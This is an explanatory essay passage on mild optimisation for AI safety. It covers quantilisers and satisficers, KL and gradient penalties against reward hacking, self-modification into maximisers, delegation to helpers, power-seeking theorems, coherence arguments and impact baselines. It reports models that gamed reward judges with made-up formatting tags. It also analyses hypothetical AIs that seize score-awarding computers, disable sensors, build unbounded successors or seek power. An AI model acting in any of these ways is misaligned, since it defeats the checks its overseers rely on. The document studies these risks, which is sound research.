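An optimiser that can write only 20 bits has about a million plans to choose from. If each makes up about a millionth of the base distribution, a quantiliser with q at one in a million must choose the best of them or something as good. Conversely, if a computer generates a fixed list of random plans from the base distribution, one from the top millionth should turn up within the first few million entries. An optimiser could pick it out by its number on the list, which takes only a little over 20 bits. Each agent can therefore match the other's score with a few extra bits. Safety researchers had already considered restricting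 what a powerful AI can output and found this inadequate, so quantilising would add nothing new.

The comparison, though, covers only how well the two agents score, not how much harm they do. It also assumes that a plan's base probability depends on how short its description can be. That may be true if the base distribution consists of random computer programs, where a short program that builds a dangerous AI wouldn't be especially rare. It isn't true of human behaviour. Technicians almost never give the command to switch off a mail server, though it is only a few characters long. An optimiser with a tight limit on length could give this command every time, while the quantiliser with q at 1% gives it at most once in 10,000 decisions.

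The objection is more convincing when applied to small values of q. A plan for something very difficult may take hundreds of bits to single out from ordinary behaviour. A quantiliser strong enough to find it would need 1/q to be so large that the guarantee would be useless.

### When no ordinary action solves the task

How large q can safely be depends on how often ordinary people succeed at the task and how often they cause a disaster. Let s be the base probability of an action that solves the task, and d that of a disastrous one. The quantiliser succeeds with a probability of at most s/q, so it can succeed half the time only if q is no more than 2s. But then the best limit it can guarantee on the probability of disaster is

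d / q = d / (2s).

To keep this at 1% or less, s must be at least 50 times d. Many everyday tasks easily meet this condition. But suppose the task is to discover a cure that no one has been able to find, and a person attempting it would have a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding it and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. The formula then gives 500,000, which guarantees nothing because no probability can exceed 1. The agent might still be safe if the disastrous plans score badly and drop out of the top fraction, but its designer would need another way to show that.

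If q is too large, most of the remaining plans are mediocre, and if it is too small, the only ones left may be those that score high because of errors in the proxy. The agent could instead choose among all plans that score within, say, 5% of the best, which would remove the mediocre ones but make it more likely that only harmful ones remain. If every high-scoring plan is harmful, the proxy is too flawed for any value of q to help.

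A designer may be able to arrange the task so that a safe plan scores well. For example, an AI might get credit for only one paperclip and have a robot arm and equipment for melting and stretching steel within reach. A simple plan then scores close to the maximum. Many small variations on it should be just as safe, and together they could make up most of the top fraction of plans. But the designer must be able to tell in advance that a safe plan exists, which is easy for a paperclip and much harder for the work people would want a superintelligence to do.

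### Where the base distribution comes from

A designer also has to choose a base distribution. Making all possible plans equally likely would be simple, but nearly all of them would be useless, so q would have to be extremely small to find a good one. Gillen recommends a model that imitates people, or at least a set of policies whose results people can evaluate.

A model of human behaviour will contain errors, and the quantiliser multiplies them. If technicians switch off the server once in a million cases but the model's estimate is once in 10,000, a quantiliser with q at 1% may do it once in a hundred. Such errors are hard to detect, because even a million recorded cases would contain only about one example. A superintelligence would also have many options that people have never had, and errors about these are even harder to detect because the records contain no examples.

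Drawing the samples also takes work. An agent needs about 1/q draws to find one action in the top fraction q, which is practical when q is 1% but not when it is one in a trillion. At one in a trillion, the agent would have to search for good actions instead, and a search doesn't automatically find them in proportion to their base probabilities. In an online discussion at the research organisation Forethought, one participant called training a quantiliser an open problem. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a design that someone could build.

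### When quantilising beats imitating or maximising

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when quantilising gives the best guarantee. He divides what the designer wants into a part that the proxy measures and a hidden part that it leaves out. The agent can also learn from human demonstrations. They may not be perfect, but their hidden part is no worse than −k on average. The best strategy then depends on how good or bad the hidden part can be:

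- If it can be very bad but never better than zero, quantilising gives the best guarantee. The agent achieves at least its expected proxy score minus k/q.
- If it can be very good but its losses have a limit, the best guarantee comes from either maximising the proxy or imitating the demonstrations.
- If there is no limit in either direction, only imitation gives any guarantee.

The last result may seem surprising, since a quantiliser stays fairly close to what people do. But suppose that half of all ordinary actions have hidden benefits worth 1,000 and the other half do hidden harm of the same size. Imitating people would do no net harm, because the benefits and harms would cancel out. A quantiliser that happened to favour the harmful half would do the harm without the offsetting benefits. Taylor acknowledged that quantilisers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad.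 This could matter a great deal for an AI with long-term influence, because even small actions can have large consequences many years later.

Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks where the proxy was deliberately misleading. In the first, a car between two hills had to reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In the second, a robot had to hop forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. The third was a pinball video game in which the player can score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The proxy was the game's score, and the true reward subtracted a penalty for the time the ball spent trapped. People playing the tasks provided 901 recorded demonstrations for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball. Carey's quantilisers were neural networks trained to imitate only the best-scoring recordings,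 with cutoffs ranging from the top half to the top 1%.

Agents that maximised the proxy got high proxy scores and low true rewards in all three tasks, and the quantilisers did better. In the hopping task, the quantiliser with q at 1% also clearly beat plain imitation, but those with a larger q performed about the same as imitation. The quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. One possible reason for the poor pinball result is that the top 1% of 380 recordings is only about four games, which is very little to learn from. The experiments support quantilising over maximising a bad proxy, but give only weak evidence that it improves on copying people.

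### A bigger target for the goal

Gillen's proposal partly answers the problem in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can tell in advance where a proxy will break down. The designer can measure how accurate the proxy is for ordinary behaviour and use that to calculate how much it can safely be optimised, without having to find the point where it fails.

Suppose the proxy gives every plan a score from 0 to 1, and that for plans drawn from the base distribution it differs from the true value by k on average. By Taylor's theorem, the average error for the plans that a quantiliser chooses is at most k/q. If ordinary plans are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2, so the expected true value is at least

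1 − q/2 − k/q.

With k at 0.005, the table shows what each value of q guarantees.

| q | Expected proxy score | Largest possible loss from errors | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 0.1% | 0.9995 | 5 | none |

The best q is 10%. At 1% the agent gets a higher proxy score, but its guaranteed value is no better than if it simply imitated people. A better proxy allows more optimisation. If the designer improved the proxy until k was 0.00005, the best q would be 1% and the guaranteed value 0.99.

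Gillen's own method uses a more detailed description of the uncertainty. The agent has a range of possible goals and a limit on how badly that range misjudges the true goal for ordinary behaviour. A designer can estimate this limit from examples held back from training. The agent then chooses how to act so that the worst case within the limit is as good as possible. The result is often a quantiliser, but sometimes the agent also avoids the highest-scoring plans because their scores are too uncertain.

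More goals become acceptable when an AI searches less hard for the best plan. A maximiser needs a goal that is right for every plan it could think of, including plans no person has imagined, but a softer optimiser's goal only has to be right for ordinary plans, because it will rarely choose strange ones. A designer could give it the goal of running one experiment without first writing down everything people care about. Gillen hopes to use such an agent to help with AI safety research.

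The method depends on the AI's work resembling the situations where the designer measured the proxy. A reader also pointed out that people will always be tempted to allow a little more optimisation, because each step adds only slightly to the risk, and that they may not notice they have gone too far until the damage is done. Gillen thought the temptation might be weaker if q came from a calculation instead of a guess, but agreed that people would still want to get around the limits his version put on the AI's abilities. The limit can also fail if the agent draws a plan that hands its work to a maximiser.

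### The same idea in language models

Developers already use a form of mild optimisation when they train language models. After a model has learned to predict text, they improve it by reinforcement learning, in which it tries out answers and becomes more likely to give those that score well. The score often comes from a reward model, a second AI that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. This is only a proxy, and a model that finds answers with undeserved high scores will learn to give more of them, which researchers call reward hacking. To prevent this, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The standard penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

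KL = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / γ(a)),

where p(a) is the probability that the model in training gives answer a, and γ(a) is the probability that the reference model gives it. Training aims for the highest value of

expected score − β × KL,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Gillen points out that a similar objective leads to a quantiliser, if every answer above the cut-off is multiplied by 1 and every answer below it by 0. The reference model thus plays the part of the base distribution.

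But a KL penalty doesn't give Taylor's guarantee. It limits the average departure from the reference model, while a quantiliser limits how much more likely each action can become. A quantiliser with q at 1% has a KL divergence from the reference model of ln(100), or about 4.6. If the reference model gives a disastrous answer one time in a million, another model with the same KL divergence could give it 38% of the time and otherwise behave exactly like the reference model. The quantiliser would give it at most 0.01% of the time.

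Whether training would lead to such a model depends on the scores. Giving the disastrous answer every time would have a KL divergence of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, so it would be worth doing if it raised the score by more than 13.8β. A reference model may also be uncertain in unfamiliar situations and spread its probability over many strange answers, which would make the penalty for giving one of them small when the restraint was most needed.

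El-Mhamdi and Hoang's point that the damage depends on how often a proxy makes very large errors applies here too. Suppose one in a million of the reference model's answers gets an undeserved score of 1,000, and one in a trillion gets a score of a million. A model that gives the first kind of answer once in a thousand times gains 1 point on average, with a KL divergence of about 0.006. If it gives the second kind equally often, it gains 1,000 points with a divergence of only about 0.02. With rarer answers and still larger errors, the model could get an almost unlimited score while staying very close to the reference model and being no more useful than before. This wouldn't work if the errors grew only as fast as the logarithm of the answers' rarity, because the penalty would then grow as fast as the score.

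A designer could use a stricter measure of distance, such as the chi-squared divergence, Σ p(a)² / γ(a) − 1, which rises steeply when a rare answer becomes common. It is at most 99 for the quantiliser with q at 1%, but about 145,000 for the model that gives the disastrous answer 38% of the time. The average error can grow by at most the square root of the divergence times the standard deviation of the errors under the reference model, or about ten standard deviations for the quantiliser. This limit helps only if the standard deviation is finite and reasonably small, so the designer still needs to know something about the proxy's worst errors.

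### Training without staying close

Recent work has looked for ways to prevent reward hacking while letting a model move further from its starting point. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026) note that the KL penalty slows training and that some developers have dropped it for tasks with fixed rules for marking answers. They first tested reference resets, which replace the reference model with the current model at regular intervals, so that the penalty keeps the model near its recent state rather than its starting point.

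In the first experiment, small language models learned to summarise Reddit posts. A larger reward model stood in for human judgement, so the researchers could check whether improvements were real. One model had a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour). It beat the reference summaries 62.2% of the time after training with an ordinary KL penalty, and 78.1% with resets. Resets also helped two of the other three models, but the last did slightly better with the ordinary penalty (82.5% against 82.0%). In theory, the ideal result after several resets is the same as the ideal result of dividing the original penalty's strength by the number of resets. In practice, weakening the penalty didn't work as well, so the benefit must come from how the training proceeds.

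Ackermann and colleagues think the reason is that resets lead the model to flatter regions, where small changes to the model make little difference to its score. If two nearly identical answers get very different scores, at least one score is probably wrong, because true quality rarely changes so abruptly. A sharp peak in the score is therefore probably an error in the proxy. Their second method, gradient regularisation, targets flat regions directly by penalising how steeply the score changes with the model's parameters, and it doesn't require the model to stay close to a reference model.

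They compared it with the KL penalty on several tasks. The first row of the table shows how often another AI judged a model's answers to general instructions to be better than the reference answers. The other rows show the percentage of school mathematics problems a model answered correctly. During training, either a fixed rule or a small AI judge marked the answers to these problems.

| Task and model size | Before this training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
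|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 3 billion parameters | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, fixed rule, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, AI judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, AI judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

In the last row, the model trained without a penalty ended up giving almost no correct answers, although it had solved over a third of the problems before the training. In the same experiment, the smaller model filled its answers with brackets and made-up formatting tags that fooled the judge. The KL penalty prevented the collapse, so even a limit on average departure can be useful. Under the fixed rule, however, the smaller model did better without the penalty.

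These models are tiny by current standards, and their tricks were crude. The theory behind gradient regularisation also has a gap, as Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge. A region can be flat and still be wrong, in which case the method could encourage reward hacking, though they didn't see this in their experiments. It would be a serious concern with a superintelligence, because a plan to take control of the computer that awards the scores might lead to such a region. The AI would then get full marks whatever it answered, so small changes in its behaviour wouldn't affect its score. A quantiliser would at least rarely choose such a plan, provided the plan was rare enough in its base distribution.

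## Would a lazy AI stay lazy, or build something that is not?

A limit on an AI's target or search applies to the AI's own decisions. But an AI that can write software can also rewrite its own code or build a successor, and the successor may not have the same limit.

### Why a satisficer might become a maximiser

In 2011 Armstrong argued that a self-improving satisficer has an easy way to reach its threshold, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. The argument has three steps:

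1. A maximiser with utility function U takes the best action at every decision, while a satisficer with the same U sometimes takes a worse one. Judged by U, a maximiser in the satisficer's place does at least as well: E(U | maximiser) ≥ E(U | satisficer).
2. If the satisficer has an acceptable plan, becoming a maximiser is acceptable too, because the maximiser will carry out either that plan or a better one.
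3. The plan may be complicated, while the change to the AI's own code may be simple. Becoming a maximiser is then the easier way to reach the threshold.

Armstrong concluded that a satisficer is probably as dangerous as a maximiser unless its designers find a very good way to ban this trick. He made an exception for cases where other agents punish an AI for being a maximiser.

The comparison works only if both agents measure success the same way. A satisficer that wants a high chance of having at least nine paperclips would do badly if it were replaced by an agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips, since that agent might stake everything on a lottery. The satisficer would accept an agent that maximises the chance of having at least nine, but that is the capped agent that took over a factory.

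Sometimes a satisficer can reach its threshold only by changing itself. One of Armstrong's readers imagined a game show that starts with a coin toss. A contestant who loses the toss gets 8 paperclips. A contestant who wins can take 9, or refuse them and get 10. A satisficer with a threshold of 9 knows that it would take the 9, so before the toss it expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5 clips, which isn't enough. As a maximiser it would hold out for the 10 and expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9. A satisficer that could commit to a plan in advance wouldn't need to change its code, because it could commit to refusing the 9, as a maximiser would.

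Most satisficers are not in this position. If running the clip machine once already gives an expected 9 clips, the agent is satisfied and gains nothing by becoming a maximiser. Satisficers therefore don't generally want to become maximisers. But a satisfied agent also has no reason to avoid becoming one, because the threshold doesn't rank the plans that meet it.

The remaining argument is that the change goes only one way. A maximiser won't change back, because a satisficer would do no better by the maximiser's measure and would probably do worse. Even a small chance of changing therefore adds up over many tasks, unless something other than the threshold prevents the change. If each task carries a 1 in 1,000 chance that the satisficer chooses a plan that turns it into a maximiser, the chance that it has become one after 1,000 tasks is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

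A designer might try to prevent this by requiring that the agent's expected utility never fall below the threshold. But the agent could meet that requirement by switching off its sensors once its expected utility reached the threshold, because its estimate can't fall if it receives no new information.

### Handing the work to a helper

An AI that dislikes effort has a reason to build something more energetic. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, another page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a very lazy person who sees an easy way to create a much harder-working mind and leave all the work to it.

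Suppose an AI gets 200 points for a completed task and loses one point per unit of effort. Doing the task takes 100 units, and building a tireless helper to do it takes 5. The AI scores 200 − 100 = 100 if it does the task and 200 − 5 = 195 if it builds the helper. If a lazier AI loses w points per unit of effort, the helper saves it 95w points, so a very lazy AI would rather build an unreliable helper than do the work. The table assumes that a failed task is worth nothing.

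| Points lost per unit of effort | Score for doing the task | Score for building a reliable helper | Chance of success above which the AI prefers the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 150 | 197.5 | 76.25% |
| 1 | 100 | 195 | 52.5% |
| 2 | 0 | 190 | 5% |

The result depends on the helper taking little effort to build. A weak AI might need 10,000 units of effort to build one, if it could build one at all, so it would do the task itself. Its developers would see an AI that worked no more than it had to and built nothing. As the AI became more capable, building a helper would take less effort, and once it took less than 100 units, the same dislike of effort would favour building one. An AI that expected ten such tasks would build a reusable helper even if that took 900 units, since doing all the tasks itself would take 1,000.

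A lazy AI that builds a helper has no reason to make the helper lazy too, because the helper's work takes no effort from the AI. The AI may not bother to give the helper a way to stop, so the helper could keep working long after the AI was satisfied. Even a helper that isn't a maximiser could do damage. For example, a simple machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself could use up a great deal of metal.

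Yudkowsky and Soares add that a lazy AI wouldn't mind curing its own laziness if there were an easy way to do it. That depends on the kind of laziness. An AI with a threshold wouldn't mind, but the AI in the table would stay lazy and build the helper instead, because its own future effort would count against its present score.

### Charging the AI for its helpers

A designer could have the AI minimize its helpers' effort as well as its own. If the helper also needs 100 units to do the task, delegating takes 105 in total, so the AI does the work itself. If the helper needs only 50, delegating takes 55, so the AI can save effort by delegating even when the helper's work is counted.

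*Mild optimization* applies the same idea to the strength of an AI's search. If a designer sets a limit θ on how hard an AI may optimise, building a second AI that keeps to θ could count as a mild solution, but building one that optimises harder should not, even if building it takes little effort. The article would also apply the limit to optimisers that the AI creates as a by-product, in its surroundings or within itself.

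The difficulty is deciding what counts as a helper. Even a thermostat forces part of the world to a particular temperature, and there are many possible devices between a thermostat and a second AI. An AI could also persuade a company to do the work, or publish instructions for strangers to follow. A charge for AIs that it builds would miss all of these. To cover them, the designer has to count everyone's extra effort:

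charge = own effort + Σ (effort of others with the AI − their effort without it).

If a company's computers would have used 300 units anyway but use 10,300 after a request from the AI, the extra 10,000 count against the AI. Calculating this requires estimating what the company would have done if the AI had never existed, so the penalty becomes an impact measure with the world without the AI as its baseline. It can also fail as impact measures do. Because the formula subtracts effort that others no longer make, an AI could offset a helper's 10,000 units by shutting down a data centre that would have used the same amount.

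### Approving of oneself and rejecting the alternatives

Yudkowsky's *Mild optimization* explains why satisficing is hard to preserve by distinguishing reflective consistency from reflective stability. A design is reflectively consistent if an agent of that design approves of its own way of deciding. It is reflectively stable if the agent also rejects other ways of deciding, both for itself and for its successors. A satisficer's design is consistent because it would accept another satisficer as a successor, but it isn't stable because it may accept a maximiser too. A maximiser rejects a satisficing successor whenever that successor would do worse by the maximiser's own measure.

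A satisficer could also become more like a maximiser by small steps. After finding ten acceptable plans, it could sort them and take the best with about as much effort as choosing one at random. A rule against building maximisers would have to cover every such shortcut. The article considers one kind of satisficer that would be safe from this problem because it would do all its thinking with fixed algorithms known not to maximise, and would never set up a computation more complicated than a pocket calculator's. A superintelligence that had to write software could hardly work under that restriction.

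Quantilisers are closer to stable than satisficers. A quantiliser will seldom build a maximiser if people in its position hardly ever would, but it still can. Plans that involve a maximiser probably score very well on the proxy, so most of them would be among the top-scoring plans it chooses from, and it would build one about as often as the guarantee allows. Over many decisions the risk adds up, as it did with the office's mail server.

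The chance of building a powerful optimiser could be much higher if the AI's job is AI research, because some researchers build such systems as part of their job, while an office technician almost never does. Suppose one in 50 actions in the base distribution starts training such a system, and these actions have the highest scores. A quantiliser with q at 2% would then always choose one of them.

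A stronger form of stability might come from the agent's beliefs. As the article points out, quantilising is the best policy for an agent that thinks an adversary can make unlikely outcomes extremely bad, limited only by a cap on the average loss from ordinary behaviour. If the cap is 1 point, the adversary could attach a loss of 1,000 points to an outcome that ordinary behaviour produces one time in 1,000. An agent that aimed for that outcome would lose 1,000 points, while one that spread its choices over the top 1% of ordinary behaviour would lose at most 100 on average. An agent with this belief would have a reason to reject a successor that maximised the proxy. But it would lose that reason if it decided there was no adversary, and a quantiliser that merely draws actions and sorts them has no such belief.

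Nobody has yet found a design that is stable, practical for an agent with limited computing power, and adjustable in how mildly it optimises. *Mild optimization* treats finding one as part of a wider open question, the "Other-izer Problem", of what an AI could do instead of maximising or satisficing.

### Do most goals lead to power?

Even a satisficer that never changes its design may tend to seek power, according to a theorem about decision rules. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, introduces the theorem with a choice between two boxes of playing cards. Box A holds a diamond, and box B holds a heart and a spade. The agent can take one card. Suppose one card is worth 10 to it, another 5 and the last 0. There are six ways to assign these values, each representing a different goal. In the table, the satisficer picks at random among the cards worth at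 least 3.

| Diamond (box A) | Heart (box B) | Spade (box B) | Maximiser's choice | Satisficer's chance of choosing box B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | A | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | A | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | B | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | B | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | B | 100% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | B | 100% |

The maximiser chooses box B for four of the six goals, because B has two of the three cards. The satisficer favours B for two goals and has no preference between the boxes for the other four. Averaged over all six goals, both agents choose box B two-thirds of the time.

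Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove a general version. They call a decision rule retargetable from A to B if rearranging the values in any goal that favours A can make the agent favour B. Suppose there are n ways to rearrange each such goal, and that no two goals lead to the same rearranged one. Then at least n times as many goals must favour B:

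number of goals favouring B ≥ n × number of goals favouring A.

The proof only has to count them. For the maximiser, n is 2. Swapping the diamond's value with the heart's, or with the spade's, turns each of the two goals that favour A into two that favour B, and the resulting four are all different. The satisficer passes trivially, since it has two goals that favour B and none that favour A. (The paper's caption gives the share of goals that strictly favour the larger set as two-thirds for satisficers too, but its own figures show one-third, with ties for the rest.)

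For an AI, box B represents the outcomes it can reach only by staying switched on or gaining resources. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost can reach only one outcome, while a player who survives can still eat an apple or a cherry. If the outcomes that require power contained a million copies of those that don't, the theorem would give odds of at least a million to one in favor of them. Weakening the search doesn't remove this tendency, because the theorem covers every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes, including one that always picks the worst.

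However, Turner and Tadepalli prove the result only for particular kinds of mild optimiser. Their satisficer chooses at random among all acceptable outcomes. An agent that used Simon's stopping rule and always looked at the diamond first would take it for four of the six goals, which reverses the count. Their quantiliser has a base distribution that makes all outcomes equally likely, although quantilisers are mainly meant to start from ordinary human behaviour. Suppose people choose the diamond 98% of the time and each of the other cards 1% of the time. With q at 50%, the two cards in box B make up at most 2 of the 50 percentage points that the agent keeps, so it chooses the diamond at least 96% of the time, whichever goal it has.

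The theorem also concerns agents that can choose between outcomes, not just actions. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random. An agent needs some skill before a change of goal can make it do something different. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a key lies in the first room and a sword lies further on. The learning algorithm DQN was too poor at exploring to leave the first room, so no change in the rewards for these items could make it fetch the sword. A better algorithm would fetch whichever item was worth more. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect power-seeking to appear as training methods improve. If they are right, the absence of power-seeking in weak systems is poor evidence about strong ones.

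### Why a count of goals may say little about real AI

The theorem gives the rearranged goals equal weight, but developers don't choose goals at random. Turner acknowledges that they usually try to specify good ones. The theorem applies to a smaller set of plausible goals only if that set still includes the rearranged ones. If the designer in the card example were sure that the diamond was worth 10, only the first two rows of the table would remain, and a maximiser would always choose box A.

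Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an agent may not pursue power even when it would be useful for the agent's goal. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He thinks a convincing argument for catastrophe must show that many AIs would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and he argues that the power-seeking theorems don't show this. His criticism focuses on an earlier version of the theorems, which assumed optimal behaviour.

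Having several values doesn't exempt an agent from the counting argument, since a utility function can include everything the agent cares about. Someone who wants money but hates robbery has a utility function that ranks robbery low. The question is how likely training is to produce such a function, and counting can't answer it. Thorstad's point about degree is harder to dismiss, because choosing the larger box may mean no more than staying switched on. Turner says researchers don't yet formally understand whether power-seeking policies tend to disempower others, and he presents the step from keeping options open to a conflict with humanity as speculation.

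The goal an AI ends up with, if any, also need not match the reward used in training. A footnote in Turner and Tadepalli cites Turner's argument that rewards change the network but don't ensure that it will seek reward in new situations. Turner later described the focus on optimal agents as misleading. He also worried that publishing the more general theorem would encourage mistaken ideas about AIs as utility maximisers, though he still thought it informative about agents that choose by comparing outcomes. In his dissertation he had put the chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70%, but by September 2024 he was less pessimistic about the technical problem.

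### Would an AI correct a goal that is not a utility function?

Omohundro argues that an agent must behave like a maximiser or be open to exploitation, which would give a satisficer a positive reason to change. Armstrong and Levinstein repeat the claim that goals which are not utility functions are unstable. If the claim is right, laziness that comes from such a goal would not last.

A satisficer can make bad trades. If it expects 12 clips and has a threshold of 9, a trader could persuade it to give up three for nothing. But it would refuse to give up a fourth, because that would take it below its threshold. Traders can exploit it only for the surplus above its threshold, so the risk of exploitation is a weak reason for it to redesign itself.

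Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, disputes the inference that an agent that avoids exploitation must pursue goals in a dangerous way. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains the reasoning. Whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks that exact history highest. An AI that sorts the mail and then does nothing for a week maximises a function that gives 1 to doing exactly that and 0 to everything else. So even if an advanced AI must behave as if it maximised some utility function, it could still be lazy. The conclusion that it would be dangerous depends on a further assumption, that the function concerns things in the world that more resources would help to secure.

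Grace (2021) disagrees with Shah, arguing in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that there is still a pressure toward such behavior. This pressure could arise because an AI that cares about an outcome has a reason to get rid of any habit that gets in the way. Whether a lazy AI has such a reason depends on why it stops at nine clips. If it wants as many clips as possible but a rule makes it stop early, it has a reason to remove the rule, since it would then get more clips. If it has no use for a tenth clip, it would gain nothing by removing the rule.

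The philosopher Elliott Thornley goes further than Shah and denies that the theorems behind Omohundro's argument exist. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley reviews the results usually cited and finds that none proves the claim the argument depends on. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. Nothing in the theorem is about exploitation. Thornley argues that Omohundro tried to derive these conditions from a lack of vulnerabilities but overlooked two of them, completeness and continuity.

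Completeness matters most here. It requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley gives the example of someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. They may have no preference, and may still have none if the egg comes with an extra dollar. An indifferent person would prefer the egg once the dollar was added. Someone who still has no preference has incomplete preferences, so they can't be represented as maximising expected utility.

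The standard argument against such gaps is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off. Suppose an agent starts with an egg and a dollar. It has no preference between these and the album, so it may swap them for the album. It also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so it may then swap the album for the egg, which leaves it a dollar poorer. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this by never choosing an option that it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it would refuse the egg alone and keep the album.

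This policy protects the agent from every money pump that depends on gaps in its preferences. Thornley proves that following the policy never requires the agent to act against a preference, as long as its strict preferences are transitive (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z), it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. A 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson offers money pumps for all four conditions, but the pumps for the three conditions other than completeness assume completeness. A follow-up, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the disputed claim more precisely and proves that it is false in general.

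These criticisms undermine the claim that an advanced AI must become a maximiser to avoid exploitation, but they don't show that an AI with incomplete preferences would stay as it is. If it has no preference between building a lazy successor and building a maximiser, it can build either without acting against its preferences. Thornley's policy would stop it from building the maximiser only if it had already turned down something it preferred to the maximiser. To keep the AI lazy, its designers would have to give it a preference for lazy successors and a way to recognise them.

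## Can impact be measured against a world without the AI?

Counting the work of an AI's helpers as part of the AI's impact requires a comparison with a world in which the AI never ran. Armstrong and Levinstein worked out several ways to make that comparison. Their paper contains formulas and thought experiments but no trials.

### A capped goal and an uncapped penalty

Their AI maximises

U = u − μR,

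where u is its score for the task, R measures its impact, and μ sets how much impact counts. The task score has a cap that is fairly easy to reach, while the penalty has none. Suppose an AI earns one point per paperclip up to 1,000, as in the LessWrong post *The mathematics of reduced impact help needed*, which sketches earlier versions of several of these measures. Any plan with a penalty above 1,000 then scores worse than doing nothing. Without the cap, the AI could make up for a larger penalty by making more paperclips.

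An uncapped penalty is also dangerous, because very unlikely outcomes can dominate the AI's decisions. Arbital describes a proposed penalty that was a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero in some imaginable universes, making the penalty enormous. An AI with this penalty would have spent all its effort on making those universes even less likely. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion-point penalty lowers the AI's expected score by 1,000 points, as much as the whole paperclip task is worth. To prevent this, the penalty for an outcome must not grow faster than the outcome's probability shrinks.

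### The world where the AI stayed off

The baseline is the world as it would probably be if the AI had never been switched on. An AI that is certain it is running can't calculate this baseline, because probabilities conditional on an event it considers impossible are undefined. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the same problem in a different design, an AI that makes predictions on the assumption that its answers will have no influence. If that assumption contradicts what the AI has learned, any prediction may seem valid.

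Armstrong and Levinstein therefore make the AI's start slightly uncertain. The signal that switches it on must pass through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X be the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X the event that the gas blocks it. Since ¬X could happen, the AI can estimate what the world would be like if it did. That estimate doesn't depend on how unlikely ¬X is, so the designers can make ¬X very unlikely and almost always get to use their AI.

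If the signal failed, people would probably try again, so the world without the AI would soon contain one. The designers would have to make the AI ignore those later attempts. Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest sealing the AI in a box so that nobody can see whether it is on. The box is meant to ensure that any visible difference between the two worlds comes from the AI's decisions and not from people's reactions to its existence, rather than to stop the AI from acting. Most later work uses a baseline in which the AI is present but does nothing, and some of it restarts the comparison at every step. Lindner and colleagues point out that an idle AI isn't quite the same as an absent one, because its presence alone can affect its surroundings.

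### Why everything has an impact

Even the smallest difference between the two worlds spreads. Arbital notes that twitching a thumb sends out gravitational ripples that will eventually exert tiny forces on atoms across the galaxy. Chaotic systems such as the weather turn small differences into large ones. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, so votes differently and changes who wins. They don't want this to count as high impact, since many minor things could have swung such an election.

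They propose comparing predictions made in advance. Before breakfast, the AI can't tell how apricots will affect the vote, so it gives each candidate about the same chance with or without its help. The order of the calculation matters. If the AI estimates the chance of a hurricane in each place with X and with ¬X, and then subtracts, the differences are close to zero. But if it directly estimates how much the two histories will differ, it will expect a large difference, because it knows the hurricanes will strike different places even though it can't say where.

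Lindner and colleagues recommended comparing probabilities in this way, but as of 2021 they knew of no impact measure that had put the idea into practice. They also warned that an AI able to predict the detailed consequences of its actions would see large effects everywhere and might do nothing. Arbital raises the opposite worry, that an AI might release a poison because it can't foresee who will be hurt. Suppose a poison will kill 100 people in a city of a million. The AI can predict the number of deaths, but each person's risk of dying rises by only 0.01 percentage points. An impact measure that tracks only individual people might barely register the poison, even though the change in total deaths is clear.

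### Coarse graining

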